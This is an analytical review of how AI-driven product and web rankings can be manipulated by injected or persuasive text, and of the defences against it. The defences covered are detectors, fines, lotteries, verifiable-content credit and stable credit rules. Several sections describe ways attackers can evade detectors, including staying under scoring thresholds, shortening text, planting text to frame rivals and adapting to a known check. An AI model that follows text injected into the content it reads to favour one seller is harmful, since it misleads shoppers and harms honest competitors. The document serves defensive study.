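| | Paraphrase all | Truncate all | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest entries altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest entries pushed out of top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
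| Average change in an honest entry's rank | 0.68 places | 0.82 places | 0.14 places |

The percentages in the third row look small partly because they are shares of all 1,078 honest entries, most of which were never in the top three. The 120 lists have only 360 top-three places. Paraphrasing pushed out 43 honest entries, so at least 12 percent of those with a top-three place lost it. The minimum is 13 percent for truncation and just under 2 percent for SCI-Defense. When an honest entry drops out, another entry takes its place, so a defence can move sales between honest sellers just as an attack does.

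False flags are also likely to affect the same sellers repeatedly. When Yu and colleagues had the judge score 180 texts several times, the scores barely changed. If the judge flags an honest listing in one search, the listing will probably be demoted in later searches too, so a few sellers would lose much of their exposure while most would lose none.

Sellers with many certifications may be most at risk of being flagged by mistake. Dropping the authority device would have cut false flags from 1.2 to 0.5 percent without missing any more CORE attacks, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it targets invented endorsements. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of GEO, warns that strict filters against promotion may penalise small publishers that legitimately describe their products, while lax ones favour anyone who can produce a lot of content.

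A detection threshold that flags few honest entries in one catalogue can flag many in another. *GEO-Bench* set its judge to flag 5 percent of honest texts across four datasets, then applied the same threshold to a fifth dataset, where the judge flagged 13 of 30 honest product descriptions (43 percent). A platform would therefore have to measure false flags separately for each category, such as cameras, hoses or news articles.

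### What SCI-Defense misses

On web passages, SCI-Defense detected 50 percent of reasoning attacks and 77 percent of review attacks, compared with 97.5 and 100 percent on Amazon listings. Arguments for an informational page sound less like a sales pitch, so the judge has fewer signs of manipulation to find. The web test was small, though, and only 30 of its attacks lifted a page into the top three.

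Length made the CORE attacks easier to spot. The attacked listings had a median of 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest ones. A filter that flagged long texts caught 87 percent of reasoning attacks and 80 percent of review attacks. Yu and colleagues then shortened the attacked listings to the length of honest ones. The shortened listings reached the top three only 17.5 to 19 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent at full length, but 172 of the 197 that succeeded escaped detection.

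Other kinds of manipulation got very different results:

| Change to the listing | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invented endorsements | 100% |
| Invented popularity | 100% |
| Invented expert quotations | 70% |
| Exaggerated specifications | 31% |
| Several devices used gently | 26% |
| Blocks of repeated search terms | 25% |
| Invented sources | 13% |
| Added statistics | 3% |
| More confident wording | 2% |
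| Long lists of possible uses | 1% |

Most of these changes rarely moved a product into the top three, so failing to detect them did limited damage. Repeated search terms worked best, lifting 14 of 120 products into the top three, and SCI-Defense blocked only three of those 14.

Paraphrasing blocked more manipulative rewrites than SCI-Defense but also demoted more honest listings, so an operator choosing between them has to weigh the two effects. Of 51 successful manipulative rewrites, paraphrasing blocked 35 and SCI-Defense blocked 10. Another 44 listings had reached the top three after edits that Yu and colleagues class as legitimate, such as simpler language. Paraphrasing pushed 30 of these out of the top three, and SCI-Defense pushed out none.

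### When most flagged entries are honest

Honest entries usually far outnumber manipulated ones, so even a detector with a 1.2 percent false-positive rate can flag more honest entries than manipulated ones. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 entries, of which 1 percent are manipulated, roughly the rate of hidden text in résumés. A detector that catches 90 percent of manipulated entries would flag 90 of the 100, but it would also flag about 119 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 43 percent of the flagged entries would be manipulated.

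| Share of entries manipulated | Share of flagged entries that are guilty |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 4% | 76% |
| 10% | 89% |

This example combines figures from different settings. The 1 percent comes from hidden text in résumés, and the detection rates come from persuasive text in product listings and web passages. Nobody has measured all three in one market.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of whether the detector helps honest sellers overall. If 1 percent of entries carry attacks and 44 percent of attacks take first place, as in the CORE test, an honest camera entry that ranks first of ten loses about 0.015 of exposure per search on average with no defence. With the detector, it loses about 0.010, nearly all of it through the risk of a false flag, so the detector helps slightly. If fewer than about 0.65 percent of entries carried attacks, the top entry would lose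 more exposure with the detector than without it.

### Narrower ways to intervene

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker on pairs of pages to rank an original above a version rewritten to attract citations. They did not filter out pages for using statistics and citations, because good pages use them too. They also gave the answering model written lessons from earlier successes and mistakes. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3 to 6.2 percent.

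They also measured how much each answer used honest sources, compared with an answer written when there was no attack. On GPT-5.5, a simple warning in the prompt lowered the use of honest sources from 90 to 72 percent, while the attack's success rate fell only from 45 to 36 percent. The reranker alone cut attack success to 10 percent and left the use of honest sources at 99 percent. The lessons alone stopped about as many attacks but lowered the use of honest sources to 78 percent. In this test, at least, demoting suspect pages before the model wrote its answer preserved the use of honest sources better than telling the model to be careful.

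However, the rewritten pages in this test stated the same facts as the originals. The reranker might well demote pages from an honest publisher that hired a GEO service to polish its prose.

A platform can also remove one sentence and leave the entry in place. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, study software packages whose descriptions contain false claims about a competitor, such as that its developers have abandoned it. Their check tests only whether a publisher is making a claim about someone else's product, which is much easier to establish than whether the claim is true. It flagged all 72 attacks and 0.9 percent of 645 honest pairings. Some of the honest pairings it flagged contained fair comparisons, such as a package described as a faster replacement for another.

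Deleting only the flagged sentence changed 0.9 percent of honest selections for one AI agent and 2.6 percent for another, while deleting the whole description changed 12.7 and 21.0 percent. This approach works against false claims about rivals, but it can't stop a seller from lying about its own product.

### Framing a rival

A detector also lets sellers attack a rival in a new way, by planting suspicious text that the platform will blame on the rival. Sellers on Amazon have long done something similar. *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace* (2018) describes how they framed competitors by buying fake five-star reviews for their products. One victim, Zac Plansky, noticed fake reviews on a rifle scope he sold and reported them himself, according to Newser's *forget the police amazon court is the one to fear*. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews and removed his listings.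 An article excerpted by Longreads describes a pattern in which sellers use each new crackdown against rivals. When Amazon became stricter about fire hazards, some bought rivals' products, set them on fire and posted the photos as reviews.

Yu and colleagues don't test framing, because their attacker can't alter a rival's listing. Real sellers can post reviews on a rival's listing, and *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that outsiders can also edit pages on sites such as Wikipedia and post replies on forums.

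Framing an honest entry may be easier than promoting one, because the planted text only has to trigger the detector. In the SCI-Defense tests, invented endorsements and invented popularity each improved a product's rank in about a fifth of trials, but the detector flagged them every time. The same text planted in an honest entry would probably be flagged too.

The seller ranked just below the victim gains most. If A falls from first to tenth, B rises from second to first and gains 0.37 of exposure, while the camera in fifth place gains 0.04. This gives an investigator a reason to suspect B, but it isn't proof, since everyone below A benefits.

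SCI-Defense records which listing it flagged and which technique triggered the flag, but not who wrote the text. To tell whether a product's owner is a cheat or a victim, a platform would have to record who wrote each passage and when, and score the owner's description separately from the reviews. It could then ignore a suspicious review without demoting the product. Louck and colleagues note that software catalogues already link each entry to its publisher, but drop the link when they pass the text to an agent. Even a complete record may identify only an account hired to post the text. If the text is on a third-party page, ignoring it is safer than punishing whoever it promotes.

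Yu and colleagues want flagged sellers to receive notice and be able to appeal, but they didn't test either. A useful notice would show the seller the flagged passage and the reason for the flag. A person who can restore the listing should then decide the appeal quickly, because the seller can't recover sales lost while waiting. In the base-rate example, more than half of the flagged sellers would have good grounds to appeal.

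Outsiders also need to see how often the platform is wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Patent Pseudo-Court Can Halt Sellers With Scant Oversight* describes a private Amazon process for patent disputes between sellers, which has no public dockets and keeps its decision-makers and opinions secret. A ranking platform could avoid some of that secrecy by publishing how many flags it reverses on appeal.

### Attackers who know about the detector

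The CORE attacks were written to win the ranking and weren't designed to evade SCI-Defense. Yu and colleagues leave a full test against informed attackers to future work, and nobody appears to have published one since. A seller that knew the scoring rule could keep every device's score at 0.7 or below, or avoid overt persuasion altogether. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) studies attacks that add a single non-promotional sentence about a brand to an article. A persuasion detector isn't designed to find such sentences.

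Detectors for other kinds of attack have done badly once attackers adapted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports getting past every detector it tested, even several combined, though it still recommends detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two studies in which adaptive attacks beat eight defences more than 50 percent of the time and twelve others more than 90 percent. The models themselves also remain vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66 percent at the full budget.

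*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that adapted attacks drove some detectors' success rates close to zero, while harmless prompts that looked malicious caused more false alarms. In a ranking, the same detector might miss a determined attacker and demote an honest seller who writes enthusiastically.

Evading a detector helps a seller only if the text still wins the ranking. Louck and colleagues told an attacker how their check worked, and 27 of its 30 templates passed on every test entry. But the templates they then tested changed only 1.7 percent of the agent's decisions, because claims vague enough to pass were usually too vague to persuade. The shortened CORE attacks also lost much of their effect, though they still reached the top three far more often than the 7 percent typical of unattacked Amazon listings. A persuasion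 detector therefore gives less protection against informed sellers when they can write more persuasive text without exceeding its threshold.

Explaining a flag to a seller helps an honest one fix the listing, but it also shows an attacker which sentence to soften. If the platform rescores every edit, the attacker can keep revising until the text passes. Limiting rescores would slow attackers down, but it would also leave some honest sellers at the bottom of the list for longer.

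## Changing what competitors gain from an attack

A seller whose camera ranks tenth loses nothing when a detector returns the camera to tenth place, so the seller can keep trying until an injection gets past the detector. To deter that seller, the platform has to change the payoffs. It can punish the sellers it catches, make first place worth less, reward honest text, or adopt a ranking rule under which competitors eventually stop rewriting their text.

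### What a fine costs honest sellers

Suppose a successful attack gains a seller *g* and succeeds with probability *p*. The attack costs *c*, and the platform detects it with probability *d*. A detected seller pays a fine *F* but keeps whatever it has already gained. The attack is profitable when

*p*·*g* > *c* + *d*·*F*

If the platform wrongly flags honest sellers at rate *f*, each of them expects to lose *f*·*F*.

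Let *g* = 100, *p* = 0.5, *c* = 5, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.012. The values of *d* and *f* are roughly what SCI-Defense achieved on persuasive text. The attack brings in 50 on average and costs 5, so a fine of 50 cancels the expected profit of 45 (0.9 × 50 = 45). The same fine costs an honest seller 0.6 on average, but about one honest seller in 83 pays the full 50 and the others pay nothing.

If the fine deters every attacker, only honest sellers ever pay it. They still gain overall if the attacks would have cost each of them more than 0.6. An average attack takes 50 from rivals, so if 1 percent of sellers would attack without the fine, each honest seller would lose about 0.5, slightly less than the fine costs them. Honest sellers benefit from the fine if more than 1.2 percent of sellers would otherwise attack. If we also count the benefit to shoppers, the fine is worthwhile at a lower rate.

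The smallest fine that removes the profit is (*p*·*g* − *c*)/*d*, so the fine has to grow as detection gets worse. SCI-Defense caught only 31 percent of listings with exaggerated specifications. If such text won as often as in the example, the fine would have to be 145, and an honest seller would expect to lose 1.7 to mistaken fines. At a detection rate of 3 percent, the fine would be 1,500 and the expected loss 18.

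Fast detection can make the fine unnecessary. If the platform catches the attack before the seller earns anything from it, the attack is profitable only when (1 − *d*)·*p*·*g* > *c* + *d*·*F*. In the example, the left side is 5, which just covers the cost of the attack, so the seller makes no profit even without a fine.

Most platforms can't fine a seller, but they can remove it. The penalty is then the honest income the seller loses while it is absent. A five-week removal takes 50 from a seller that earns 10 a week, 500 from a wrongly flagged seller that earns 100 a week, and nothing from an obscure seller with no honest sales. A refundable deposit would put the same amount at risk for every seller, but it would also keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it.

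### Sanctions by search engines, conferences and employers

Google classes attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam. It also bans text that sites hide from visitors to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background or text with a font size of zero. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google updated the policy to explicitly mention AI responses on May 15, 2026, and was applying existing rules rather than introducing new ones.

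Google says its automated systems learn over a period of months, so a site that removes the offending text may wait a long time to recover. That delay is a severe penalty for a shop that depends on search traffic, but almost no penalty for a site set up last week to promote a product sold elsewhere. Google's policy page doesn't include a count of the sites penalised for manipulating AI responses, so we can't estimate *d* or the average *F*.

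Academic conferences threaten harsher penalties. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a prompt injection in one paper can lead to the rejection of all of an author's submissions, even if some authors didn't know about it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues call these cascading desk rejections and urge group leaders to be vigilant about the papers they put their names on. The organisers also collect offenders' names and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

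A rule that rejects all of an author's papers if one contains an injection is a stronger deterrent for authors who submit more papers. Suppose each paper has a 27 percent chance of acceptance, as at ICLR, and an undetected injection raises one paper's chance to 50 percent. An author with a single paper gains by injecting if the risk of detection is below 46 percent. An author with five papers gains only if the risk is below 15 percent, and an author with ten only if it is below 8 percent. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on senior researchers, who can check what their students submit, and the least on someone with one paper and no reputation to protect.

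Cascading rejections also make mistakes more harmful. If a detector wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of papers and nobody checked the flags, an honest author with ten papers would have an 11 percent chance of losing them all. ICML says that its chairs investigate suspected violations, which should lower that risk.

ICLR treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion. If the prompt produces a favourable review, both the authors and the reviewer who relied on the model are responsible, and the organisers can reject their submissions. ICLR's handling of a different offence, invented references, suggests how a conference could keep *f* low. Its detection software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

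The largest documented sanction was for misconduct by reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues report that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2 percent of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to those papers had used language models after agreeing not to. ICML also said it would run injection detectors on submissions, but nobody appears to have published a count of papers rejected for injections.

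Employers have no common rule on hidden prompts in résumés. The Star reports that a job seeker received five interview invitations within days of posting a résumé with one, but at least one recruiter discovered it and rejected the applicant. Another recruiter called an applicant about the white text at the bottom of his résumé, and the call ended with an apology and a laugh. That recruiter said some managers admire the trick and others consider it deceitful.

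Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* warn that hidden prompts don't work and will probably lead to rejection. The same article mentions a graduate who got six interviews from 30 applications with a hidden prompt, after getting one from about 60 without it. One person's experience can't show that the prompt was the cause, but applicants who hear such stories may well discount the warning. Most applicants also expect to be rejected anyway, so rejection adds little to *F*.

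### Why competitive effort can leave ranks unchanged

A platform that can't increase the penalty for an attack might be able to reduce what competitors gain from it. Liu and colleagues study this in a model of college admissions. Each applicant has a skill level and chooses how much effort to make. The applicant's score is the skill level multiplied by a return on effort, which grows more slowly as effort rises. The school ranks applicants by score and sets a chance of admission for each rank, with a fixed number of places overall. An applicant's payoff is the chance of admission minus an amount that grows with the effort.

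In equilibrium, when no applicant can gain by changing only their own effort, everyone has the same chance of admission as if the school had ranked them by skill before they made any effort. A more skilled applicant can reach any given score with less effort, so if a score is worth reaching for a weaker applicant, a stronger one will aim at least as high. Each successful applicant works just hard enough that nobody below the cutoff would gain by overtaking them. Liu and colleagues compare this to a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

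The school's admission rule changes how much effort applicants spend, but it can't change how they rank. The table applies the model's formulas to a school with places for a fifth of its applicants, using the functions from Liu and colleagues' charts and valuing a place at 1. The first rule admits the top fifth, and the second holds a lottery among the top three fifths.

| | Admit the top fifth | Lottery among the top three fifths |
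|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place above the cutoff | 1 | 1/3 |
| Average cost of effort per applicant | 0.130 | 0.042 |
| Average skill of those admitted | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average score of those admitted | 1.6 | 0.61 |

The places are worth 0.2 per applicant, so effort uses up 65 percent of their value under the first rule and 21 percent under the lottery.

Liu and colleagues assume that effort is useful to the school, because a student who studies for a test learns something. The lottery then looks bad for the school, since the average score of admitted students falls by more than 60 percent. An injection is useless to the shopper, who cares only about the quality of the camera. The closest equivalent of that quality in the school model is skill, which falls by 22 percent under the lottery. The argument for some randomness is therefore stronger when competitors inject than when they study.

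More randomness can sometimes help the school too. Among rules with a single cutoff, the school does best by admitting the top applicants. But if a few applicants are exceptionally skilled, a rule with two cutoffs can get higher scores from the students it admits, because the strongest applicants have to compete for the best chance of a place.

The model also includes applicants from poorly resourced schools, who score lower for the same effort. A complete lottery admits more of them than any rule with a cutoff. A small seller that can't afford to test hundreds of texts against a ranker is in a similar position, although a lottery would also help sellers of bad products.

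### Injections don't work like effort

The result that ranks stay the same probably doesn't hold for injections. It depends on better competitors being able to reach a high score more easily, but the seller of a poor camera can write a hidden command as easily as anyone else. In Chu and Hou's experiment, one invented skincare brand took about 80 percent of the recommendations from a famous brand with a single added claim.

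In the model, effort is also equally burdensome for everyone. But some sellers refuse to inject no matter what they could gain, and they fall in the ranking when others inject. Finally, one applicant's effort never changes another's score in the model, so it cannot represent interference.

When competitors are equally good, the outcome can resemble the model's. In a test by Baxi and colleagues, self-promotion stopped helping once it became common, so applicants tampered with their résumés for almost no gain. But an honest applicant among them could still lose. The experiment also compared résumés of similar quality, so it can't confirm that better applicants would keep their lead.

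### First place or one chance in three

If a recommender always names the top-ranked camera, reaching first place guarantees a recommendation. If it instead picks one of the top three at random, a seller from outside the top three who reaches first place gains only a 1/3 chance of being recommended. With the earlier numbers, the average gain from an attack drops from 50 to about 17, and a fine of 13, rather than 50, is enough to deter it. The expected loss for an honest seller falls from 0.6 to 0.16.

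The lottery also removes any reason for the second camera to attack the first, since they already have equal chances. If an outsider does get into the lottery, the third camera loses its 1/3 chance and the first two lose nothing.

However, the attacker no longer needs to reach first place. Third place used to be worth nothing and is now worth 1/3. If an injection is three times as likely to reach the top three as to reach first place, the lottery doesn't reduce the average gain.

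The lottery also gives shoppers worse recommendations when there is no attack. Suppose the three best cameras are worth 10, 9 and 5 to a shopper, and the attacker's is worth 2. Without an attack, the shopper gets 10 if the model always recommends the best camera, and an average of 8 under the lottery. If an attack succeeds, the shopper gets 2 if the model always recommends the top camera, and an average of 7 under the lottery. In this example, the lottery is better for shoppers only if attacks succeed in more than about 29 percent of searches. In a market with few attackers, shoppers would get worse recommendations in exchange for protection they rarely need, unless the three best products are nearly equal.

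An older result gives another reason to tolerate some noise. *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2018) models question-and-answer sites that give extra points to the best answer. When contributors choose how much effort to put in, a site that ranks answers perfectly can never get all of them to behave as it wants. With an imperfect ranking, the site may be able to set the points so that they do. The proof requires that a better answer always has a better chance of winning, which can hold under random noise but may fail under an injection.

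### When a platform stops penalising manipulation

Fines and lotteries make attacks less attractive but give sellers no reason to write better pages. Xu and colleagues try to give them a reason with a mechanism called verifiable-content rewards (VCR). It builds on their repeated game, described earlier, in which the platform penalises manipulation less when manipulative wording is common on good pages.

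In an approximation that holds for small changes, the platform's best penalty strength is

α* = max{0, (*B* − μβρσ_qσ_m)/(*Q* + γ)}

*B* measures how quickly a small penalty reduces the supplier's citations, and ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and its manipulative wording. The other factors in the subtracted term are the platform's concern about false positives (μ), the weight its answers give to quality (β), and how much quality and manipulation vary between pages (σ_q and σ_m). *Q* + γ is a positive number that keeps the penalty from growing without limit.

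The penalty reaches zero when ρ = *B*/(μβσ_qσ_m). If *B* is 0.3 and μβσ_qσ_m is 0.5, the platform stops penalising manipulation once the correlation reaches 0.6. That choice can be right for the platform but still hurt an honest seller with a good product and plain wording, who has to compete with sellers who manipulate without penalty.

Xu and colleagues describe the likely result as inert. The platform barely penalises manipulation, the supplier has no more to gain by improving its content, and further rounds change almost nothing.

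### How VCR gives credit

VCR counts the factual claims, numbers and named sources that a rewrite makes more prominent and that the earlier version already supports. If it finds *n* of them, the document earns the credit

*r* = λ · min(*c*_max, *c*_n·*n*)

where *c*_n is the credit per claim, *c*_max is a cap, and λ sets the overall strength. The platform subtracts this credit from a suspicion score, which is higher when the rewrite was large and fits the supplier's known methods. In Xu and colleagues' example, a page for earphones earns credit for bringing forward an eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud. It earns none for adding "expert-recommended" or "industry-leading".

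With invented values of 0.1 per claim, a cap of 0.4 and λ = 1, those three facts would lower a suspicion score from 0.5 to 0.2. The platform then moves less suspicious documents earlier in the model's input and warns the model about the rest, but does not remove any documents.

Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds on shopping, general and research questions, with five documents per question and three models writing the answers. They compared VCR with a plain warning in the prompt, the removal of suspicious documents, and a filter for typical promotional phrases. Their main measure, Net, is the sum of protection and exposure. Protection is the share of the supplier's visibility after rewriting that the defence removes. Exposure is how far the supplier's final visibility is above or below its level before any rewriting. VCR had the highest Net in all nine combinations of question type and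 model, and beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

### What the 12.1 points measure

Net is a poor guide to how well a defence works. Let *V*₀ be the supplier's visibility before rewriting, *V*ₐ its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and *V*_d its visibility with the defence. The definitions then give

Net = (*V*ₐ − *V*_d)/*V*ₐ + (*V*_d − *V*₀)/*V*₀ = (*V*_d/*V*ₐ) · (*V*ₐ − *V*₀)/*V*₀

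Net is therefore the share of visibility the defence leaves in place, multiplied by the proportional gain from rewriting. For any set of rewrites that raise visibility, a defence that does nothing scores higher than one that removes some visibility.

The table gives the results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in percent. The last column follows from the published figures.

| Defence | Protection | Exposure | Net | Gain from rewriting, before defence |
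|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Removal of suspicious documents | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Phrase filter | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 19.4 |

In the first three rows, rewriting gained the supplier almost nothing, so Net had to be near zero whatever the defence did. Under VCR, rewriting raised visibility by 19.4 percent before the defence acted, so the same rewrites would have had a Net of 19.4 without any defence, instead of 16.6.

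The exposure column matters more to rivals. VCR, the prompt warning and the phrase filter all left the supplier with about as much visibility as it had before rewriting. If total visibility is roughly fixed, rivals as a group did about equally well under all three. Removing suspicious documents cut the supplier's visibility by half, which would be a heavy loss for a supplier whose edits were harmless. VCR's effect varied less across models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the prompt warning cut the supplier's visibility by 23 percent on shopping questions, while VCR cut it by only 3.5 percent.

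The best evidence for VCR is that suppliers wrote somewhat better pages under it. On shopping questions, a model graded the rewritten documents from 0 to 1, and they averaged 0.760 under VCR, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences. Factual accuracy was 0.820, compared with at most 0.788 under the others. The final answers improved less, scoring 0.520 compared with at most 0.515. Over the rounds, the platform's list of the supplier's habits came to include posing as an authentic source under the standard defence, but explanation and attributed, checkable information under VCR.

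VCR needs both the credit and the suspicion penalty. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty, the supplier collected credit without restraint and Net turned negative. VCR's Net also fell when they told the supplier exactly how the credit worked, but it stayed well above that of the prompt warning.

### Evidence that the supplier wrote

VCR checks a claim against the supplier's own earlier text, so it can't tell whether the claim is true. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement in the earlier version can still earn credit. For example, a camera maker could add a sentence deep in its listing that falsely says the battery lasts 20 hours. That edit earns no credit and may raise suspicion, but the platform skips it as trivial if it is small enough. When the maker moves the sentence to the top a month later, the false claim counts as a supported fact.

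The rule can also fail honest sellers. If an independent laboratory tests a camera and the maker adds the true result to its listing, the maker gets no credit because the earlier version doesn't contain the result, and the change may make the listing look more suspicious. A new listing also gets no credit because it has no earlier version. Xu and colleagues cite research in which about 40 percent of web pages changed within a week and about 8 percent were new, which suggests that the method would work for many pages but not for new ones.

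Checking claims against outside pages can miss invented claims if the attacker also creates the pages. In one test, the platform used a page the attacker had made to support its claims as evidence. The supplier earned almost no credit, but many of the invented claims escaped detection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the supplier's original document is safer evidence because the attacker can't control it. This holds only for documents written before the platform introduced the reward, because sellers who know the rule can write the original with it in mind.

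A platform could get better evidence by buying the camera and testing it, or by having it tested by a laboratory that the seller doesn't pay. Xu and colleagues leave trusted outside checks to future work. Checking each claim costs money, so a platform would probably test only a sample and penalize false claims.

### Ranking rules that let publishers settle

Most search engines are based on the theory that documents should be ranked by their probability of being relevant. This makes sense if the documents stay the same, but authors rewrite them to rank higher. In 2017, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland showed that when authors do this, some randomness in the ranking can serve users better than ranking strictly by relevance. Their work belongs to a field now called competitive search, which treats ranking as a game between authors.

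Dekel and colleagues extend this approach to AI systems that write an answer and cite sources. They represent each document as a point in space and the answer as a weighted average of the platform's own knowledge and the documents closest to the question. As before, publishers keep making edits that benefit them, and the outcome is stable when no such edit remains.

They compare three ways to divide the credit. The first gives all of it to the document closest to the answer. The second, softmax, divides it in proportion to exp(−β × distance), so closer documents get more. The third is linear. If there are *n* publishers, publisher *i* gets

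1/*n* + *m* × (average distance of the others − own distance)

where *m* is at most 1/*n*.

Under the linear rule, publishers always reach a stable state if the answer draws on every publisher's document. Dekel and colleagues prove this by finding a single function that changes by exactly as much as a publisher's payoff whenever that publisher edits. Every edit that increases its publisher's payoff therefore raises this function, and the edits must eventually stop if publishers ignore very small gains. Madmon and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a linear rule also brings stability in ordinary ranked search.

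The guarantee fails when the system retrieves only some of the documents, as most AI search does, because a small edit can then push a rival out of the answer. The proof therefore applies better to a niche directory with a few known sellers than to the open web.

In simulations with five publishers, the rule that gives all the credit to the closest document almost never led to a stable outcome. The softmax and linear rules always led to one when the answer used all the documents, and less often when it used fewer. But the closest-document rule usually gave users the most relevant answers and citations. It was the best choice unless the platform gave substantial weight to the publishers' welfare.

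The stable rules work partly because they reduce the reward for ranking first. Suppose the five documents lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 from the answer. With the settings in the simulations, the linear rule gives the closest document 25 percent of the credit and the furthest 15 percent. Softmax gives them 24 and 16 percent. Publishers stop editing because they have little left to gain, but users see the least relevant source more than half as often as the most relevant one.

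That flatness would also limit the effect of an injection. Suppose an injection in the last publisher's text made the system record a distance of zero without changing the answer. Under the linear rule, that publisher's share would rise from 15 to 25 percent, and the best document would lose 2.5 percentage points. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the publisher's share would rise from 0 to 100 percent, and the best document would lose all its credit.

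This protection works only if an ordinary program divides the credit. If the language model that writes the answer also selects whom to cite, an attacker can inject an instruction to ignore the rule. The formal model of publishers' behavior also overstates the penalty for dishonest edits, because it penalizes publishers for changing their text, but a hidden line leaves the visible page unchanged.

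### When the judge can be manipulated

A mechanism is truthful if each participant does best by being honest, whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, for example, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. This works because a bidder can't change how the auctioneer reads the other bids. When a language model reads several entries together, one entry's text may change how the model judges the others, so a truthful ranking would have to prevent that influence.

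Even then, a seller could mislead the model about its own product. The penalty formula assumes a fixed detection rate *d*, but if the detector is a language model, the seller's text can lower that rate. VCR has the same weakness, because a language model counts the supported claims. Xu and colleagues found that three different models all gave more credit to the rewrites made under VCR, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But the main attackers in their study wrote to win citations and did not try to give commands to the model that counts the claims.

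The reward would therefore have to depend on something the seller can't write, such as product returns or the results of test purchases. Sellers would also need to have something at stake. If the platform tests one claim in twenty, so that *d* is 0.05, the fine in the first example has to be 900 to remove a profit of 45. Many small sellers couldn't afford a deposit of that size. Monitoring returns costs less than making test purchases, but returns arrive weeks after the sale, and a rival could buy a camera and return it to make its maker look bad.

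Outcomes also don't reveal the harm to a rival whose product is just as good. If the seller of camera D uses a hidden command to take sales from the equally good camera A, D's buyers return nothing and D passes every test. To protect A's seller, the platform would still have to examine the text of D's listing or prevent commands in it from affecting the ranking.
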